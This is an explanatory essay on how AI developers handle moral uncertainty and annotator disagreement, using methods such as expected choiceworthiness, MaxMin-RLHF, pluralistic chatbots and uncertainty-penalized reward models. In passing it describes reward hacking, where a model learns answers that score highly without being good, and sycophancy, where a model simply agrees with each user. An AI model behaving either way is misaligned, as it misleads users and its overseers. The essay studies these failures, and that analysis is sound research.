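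Harsanyi's defenders have two good replies. First, if people resent being passed over without a chance, that resentment is a loss and should be counted with the others. Second, once the coin has landed on A, the users who want B are as badly off as if the developer had simply picked A, so it is unclear what the toss achieved. The natural answer is that it gave them a fair procedure, which people may be entitled to even if they would not resent its absence.

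The argument from consent has limits, but much of it seems sound to me. A gamble that everyone would accept differs from a loss that some people must bear for others, and an average doesn't capture that difference. Still, gambling is not necessarily safer in the shared world, because half the time A leaves every user there with nothing. If that mistake would be disastrous, a developer might prefer a policy that spares at least some people. Harsanyi's followers also need to know which world they are in, because the value of asking a question depends on it.

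### Rules for doubt and rules for conflict

Philosophers have developed rules for acting when one is unsure what is right. One prominent rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for cases where moral theories can be compared on a common scale. The agent multiplies an option's value under each theory by the probability of that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total.

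Suppose an AI gives 20% probability to a strict view, under which releasing the daughter from her promise is a grave wrong worth −10, and 80% to a lenient view, under which it is a mild good worth +1. Holding her to the promise is worth 0 under both. Releasing her has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 1 = −1.2, so the AI should hold her to the promise, even though it thinks this is probably the worse choice. The result depends heavily on the −10, and many philosophers doubt that we can compare the stakes of different moral theories in this way.

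The moral parliament, an idea from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, gives each moral view imaginary delegates in proportion to its probability and lets them bargain and vote, so no view can win merely by attaching enormous stakes to everything. If 20 of 100 delegates held the strict view, they would lose a simple vote on the nursing home, but they could give way on secrets and loans in exchange for support on the issue they care about most.

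Conflict between people calls for other tools. Voting counts how many people prefer each option. Bargaining aims for an agreement that each side prefers to no agreement. A worst-off-group rule picks the option under which the least satisfied group does best. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 training method that uses such a rule, among several attempts to go beyond a single reward for everyone. It also cites work in social choice that treats how to combine preferences as a moral decision, not a neutral technical one.

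The two sets of tools aren't interchangeable, even though a 20% probability and a 20% minority get the same weight in a calculation. Evidence should eventually push the probability of a false view towards zero, but a minority's claims still count however much the AI learns about what the majority wants.

Expected choiceworthiness can go wrong when an AI applies it to people. Suppose 20% of users oppose releasing the daughter and 80% mildly favour it, at +1 each. If each opponent's true loss is 3, the average is 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 = +0.2, and release wins. If they all claim a loss of 10, the average falls to −1.2 and they get their way. People, unlike moral theories, can exaggerate their stakes. Even if everyone reports honestly, the calculation treats one person's loss as the downside of someone else's bet.

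A worst-off-group rule fails in the opposite direction when the AI applies it to its own doubts. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that everyone wants A and sees a 1% chance that everyone wants B. Choosing A has an expected value of 0.99 per user. If the AI treats the two hypotheses as groups to protect, it chooses C, because A would leave the "B group" with nothing. Users then lose about 0.4 each on average to protect a group that almost certainly doesn't exist. The AI makes the same choice if it bargains between the two hypotheses as equals.

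Even when the worst-off are real people, protecting them can take more from others than it gives them. If 99% of users want A and 1% want B, choosing C instead of A takes 0.4 from each of 99 people to give 0.6 to one. Whether that is right depends on what is at stake for that person. The worst-off group may also be a statistical error, because MaxMin-RLHF uses a model to sort annotators into groups by their votes. A "group" of people who answered at random would have nearly the same score for every reply, so no reply could raise its score much. If that score happened to be the lowest, training would concentrate on preferences that nobody holds.

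Voting can be useful even for questions of fact about the shared world. If each of 101 people has an independent 60% chance of being right about a fact, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. So a majority vote about nursing homes can be excellent or terrible evidence, and an AI can't tell which from the vote count.

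Bargaining becomes more useful if people first examine what they disagree about. In an example from London and Mohseni, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange, the arborist for its seeds and the baker for its rind. Until they learn this about each other, splitting the orange in half looks like the best they can do. If each cares about only one part, giving each that part doubles both payoffs compared with half an orange. London and Mohseni prove that the parties to such a bargain should expect to gain from considering the parts separately, as long as they might turn out to weigh them differently.

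The daughter may mostly need sleep, while her father mostly dreads being among strangers. If so, a familiar night carer would serve both of them better than having him split each week between home and an institution. No such solution exists if two people want opposite things on a single point that can't be divided. London and Mohseni also prove theorems and report no experiments on how often real disputes resemble the one over the orange.

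### What to ask next

A developer with money for 100 more answers can ask 100 people once or 50 people twice. The better choice depends on what the developer wants to know. For the average preference, on the scale from −1 to +1 used earlier,

variance of the estimate = (persistent disagreement + within-person noise / answers per person) / number of people

Take the earlier 60–40 vote in which people contradicted themselves 10% of the time. Persistent disagreement was 0.76, and within-person noise makes up the other 0.20 of the total variance. The table compares this population with the one that mostly wavered, where persistent disagreement was 0.04 and noise is 0.92:

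| Population | Variance with 100 people asked once | Variance with 50 people asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly firm camps | 0.0096 | 0.0172 |
| Mostly wavering | 0.0096 | 0.0100 |

When people hold firm, opposing views, a second answer from the same person adds little, so the developer would need to ask about 90 people twice, for 180 answers, to match the precision of asking 100 people once. When people waver, a second answer from the same person is nearly as informative as one from someone new, so asking people twice is almost as precise as asking twice as many people once.

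But the developer can find out which population it has only by asking some people twice. Among 50 people asked twice, about 5 should contradict themselves in the divided population and about 23 in the wavering one. A reasonable compromise is to ask 80 people once and 20 of them a second time. The variance is then 0.012, using only the first answers, and about 2 of the 20 should contradict themselves in the divided population and about 9 in the wavering one. Saravanan and colleagues have a similar design in mind, with ordinary votes as the main source of data and repeats from a smaller subset.

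If the next decision is a vote on a single rule for everyone, the developer should probably spend the money on new people. If the decision is whether to personalise, some repeats are worth more. Many existing datasets contain too little data for that choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, for instance, had only three annotators per post and acknowledges that one person's misreading could account for a 2–1 split.

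The developer must also decide which questions to put to annotators. In active learning, a model is used to help choose which items they label next. A popular method picks the items with the highest entropy, which are those whose labels the model predicts least confidently. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, object that this assumes each item has one true label. Where people really differ, entropy may stay high however many labels are collected.

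In the earlier single-question examples, the next vote after a 200–200 split has 1 bit of entropy, but more data would remove only 0.002 bits of it. After a 4–0 vote on another question, the total entropy is 0.65 bits, and more data would remove 0.10 bits. The popular method would still collect more votes on the 200–200 question, although there is about fifty times as much left to learn about the other one.

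Gruber and colleagues describe an alternative that Baumler and others proposed in 2023. A separate model predicts how much annotators will disagree about each item, and the developer requests labels where this prediction differs most from the main model's entropy. If the main model is evenly split on a question that also splits people evenly, the developer doesn't need to request labels for it. The method could still miss a completely new topic if both models defaulted to predicting an even split.

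Who answers also matters, as the admissions chatbot showed, so Gruber and colleagues want active learning to choose annotators as well as items. They also discuss using language models as annotators, but regard the models' reliability as an open question. They propose a conceptual framework and do not test any of these ideas.

An AI can also change the form of the question. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* compares two ways of learning how often each option comes first in a larger set. In a chain, a person compares two options, then compares the winner with a third, and so on. In a ranking, the person puts the whole set in order, which takes more effort but also reveals the winner of every smaller set within it.

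By the paper's formula, about 960 people, each making a chain of two comparisons, are needed to estimate every share for three replies to the nursing-home question to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Doing the same for every set of three among ten replies would take about 230,000 people. If people ranked all ten replies instead, about 1,900 would be enough, but each would have to make at least 22 comparisons. Chains therefore suit large online platforms, while a small group of patient volunteers would do better to rank all the replies.

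Pairwise votes are sometimes enough. Suppose everyone's views lie on a line from strict to lenient, with the compromise in the middle, and nobody ranks the compromise last. If 55% prefer the compromise to releasing the daughter, and 45% prefer the strict reply to the compromise, then 10% put the compromise first. The assumption fails if some people think the compromise is worse than either alternative. The paper also assumes that people answer truthfully and without noise, so a developer who used its protocols on people who waver might mistake their inconsistency for diversity of opinion.

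### Four ways to answer a divided public

Once the chatbot has to reply, it has several ways to respect a disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define three:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time.
- A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a set of values or a school of thought.
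- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Matching a population is more useful for simulating a survey than for giving advice. If 80% of users want A and 20% want B, and the chatbot picks its replies at random in those proportions, only 68% of users get the reply they want (0.8² + 0.2²). Always giving A would satisfy 80%, and perfect steering to each user's preference would satisfy everyone. Sorensen and colleagues add that a matching model will often repeat harmful opinions if they are common, and that it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

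Steering works best in the divided world, provided the chatbot can tell what each user wants. In the example where the compromise is worth 0.6, steering is better only if the chatbot guesses right more than 60% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that guessing from a demographic group can reduce people to stereotypes.

Steering can turn into flattery, which is a harder problem. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model may reflect a population's range of views overall while simply agreeing with each user. It tells Maria that promises are sacred and Tom that they are flexible, and gives neither a serious argument for the other view. Flattery does more damage when it extends to facts. If Maria wants to keep her promise because she believes nursing homes speed up dementia, the model can respect her view of promises without endorsing her belief about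 dementia.

Overton pluralism avoids guessing, because users can read both sides and choose, but someone must still decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A popular factual mistake could qualify under the second condition. They recognise the danger of false balance and suggest that the reply could state how much support each answer has or how certain it is.

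These two remedies suit different disputes. It may help users to know that people are evenly split on whether a promise binds. But when the question is whether nursing homes speed up dementia, users need to know how strong the evidence is, and how many people believe they do is mostly irrelevant. A reply to the daughter might use both remedies by reporting what research has found about care homes, then explaining how people who accept that research still differ over the promise.

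The chatbot can also hold back or pass the question to someone else. Passing it on makes sense if that person knows more, such as a nurse who has met the father. It can also make sense when nobody knows more but someone has the authority to decide, as the daughter does about her own life. But declining to answer is not neutral. If she gets no advice and goes on caring for him, she keeps the promise by default. In the divided world, waiting for better information about what users want is pointless because the developer already has it.

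### When caution counts disagreement as a fault

Some training methods steer a language model away from answers whose reward is uncertain. A language model trained against a reward model can learn to produce answers that score highly without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. This tends to happen where the reward model had little data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes a precaution called pessimism, which assigns a lower effective reward where the reward model is uncertain. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) does this by subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each reward.

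Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies the same caution to disagreement between annotators. The method, UARD, trains several estimators of an action's value and also collects reward ratings from several annotators. With the weights that Singha uses in the experiments, the adjusted score is

adjusted score = average estimated value / (1 + spread among estimators + spread among annotators)

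where each spread is a standard deviation. The two kinds of spread have the same effect on the score, but they respond differently to more data. Suppose a reply has an average value of 6. If the estimators differ with a standard deviation of 4 and annotators agree, the adjusted score is 6/5 = 1.2. More data should bring the estimators together, and the score can then rise to 6. If instead the annotators differ because half rate the reply 10 and half rate it 2, the standard deviation is again 4 and the score is again 1.2, but no amount of data will raise it. A bland reply that everyone rates 3 has an adjusted score of 3, so it will win permanently.

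The penalty can even lower a reply's score for helping a minority. In the admissions example, the 80% of customers from high-income families valued the answer that mentions the grant at 4. If the low-income students also valued it at 4, there would be no disagreement and its adjusted score would be 4. When they value it at 10, as in the original example, the average rises to 5.2, but the spread rises to 2.4 and the adjusted score falls to about 1.5. The score drops by more than half even though some people have gained and nobody has lost. A worst-off-group rule avoids this problem because the lowest value is 4 in both cases.

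Singha's method explicitly assumes that the reward is more likely to be wrong where annotators disagree. This was true by construction in the experiments, which used simulated grids, robots and annotators. According to the paper's appendix, the three annotators reported the same true reward with different amounts of random noise, and the noisiest was especially erratic about the traps the agent was supposed to avoid. The experiments therefore included no annotators with different values. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because for the largest grid one table lists 10 trap visits by the UARD agent in the last 100 episodes and another lists 274.

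Disagreement is still sometimes a reason for caution. If two annotators out of ten reject a reply about medication, they may have noticed a dangerous interaction that the others missed. When a mistake could be irreversible, a developer may want to withhold the reply until someone finds out why they objected. There is much less reason to penalize a reply when annotators disagree about tone, religion or how binding a promise is, and even less when the chatbot can give the reply only to people who want it.

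A developer could keep the penalty for spread among the estimators and drop the one for spread among annotators. That would protect minority preferences better, but not completely. Estimates of a model's ignorance are often correlated with estimates of human disagreement, so penalizing ignorance may still penalize divisive replies. Dropping the second penalty also removes whatever protection it gave against annotators' mistakes, so the developer would have to look for those separately, for example by asking annotators to review their own labels.

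### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

A developer who treats pluralism as ignorance may see the nursing-home vote stay at 50–50, take this as a sign that the data are still poor, and keep asking annotators the same question. Or the developer may create a false consensus by settling on the majority's answer, which the chatbot then presents as the truth. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* suggests that averaging generally presents value judgements as facts, but offers this as a hypothesis because its evidence covers only one boundary in one dataset of social-media posts.

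An AI that mistakes ignorance for a real difference in values will preserve people's mistakes. In the earlier example, 30% of annotators upheld the promise only because they believed something false about nursing homes. A chatbot that steers towards each user's apparent values would give users with the same false belief advice that they would reject if they knew the facts. A chatbot that presents both sides would treat the false belief as one more perspective.

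Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a range from those where disagreement is noise to those where it reflects people's beliefs and experiences. They recommend correcting the task near the first extreme and recording the disagreement near the second. But the nursing-home question contains both kinds of disagreement, so classifying the whole task doesn't settle what to do. Gruber and colleagues also notice circular reasoning in such classifications. People take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then cite its subjectivity as a reason to accept the disagreement as genuine.

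The two-world example gives a rough idea of what each error costs when everyone must get the same reply and C is worth 0.6. A developer who believes in the shared world asks one user and gives everyone the reply that this user wants. A developer who believes in the divided world gives everyone C:

| Actual world | Developer's belief | Average value | Value to the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 1 | 1 |
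| Shared | Divided | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Divided | Shared | 0.5 | 0 |
| Divided | Divided | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Mistaking ignorance for pluralism lowers the average by 0.4, while mistaking pluralism for ignorance lowers it by 0.1. The second error is more serious when judged by how the worst-off fare, because half the users fall from 0.6 to 0.

How much evidence of agreement the developer should demand therefore depends on the standard they choose. A developer who wants to maximise the average need only think the shared world more than 20% likely before asking one user and imposing the answer on everyone. One who looks at the expected value to the worst-off would need to think it more than 60% likely.

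The choice also affects how many people to ask. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, and the developer will choose C at the first sign of disagreement. Asking one user gives an expected average of 0.75. Asking five raises it only slightly, to just under 0.8, but makes the developer much less likely to give everyone one camp's reply when the public is divided. That always happens after asking one user, but only about 6% of the time after asking five. These figures assume that nobody misreads the question. With real users, a lone dissenter among the five may belong to a minority or may have made a mistake, so the developer should ask that person why before settling for C.
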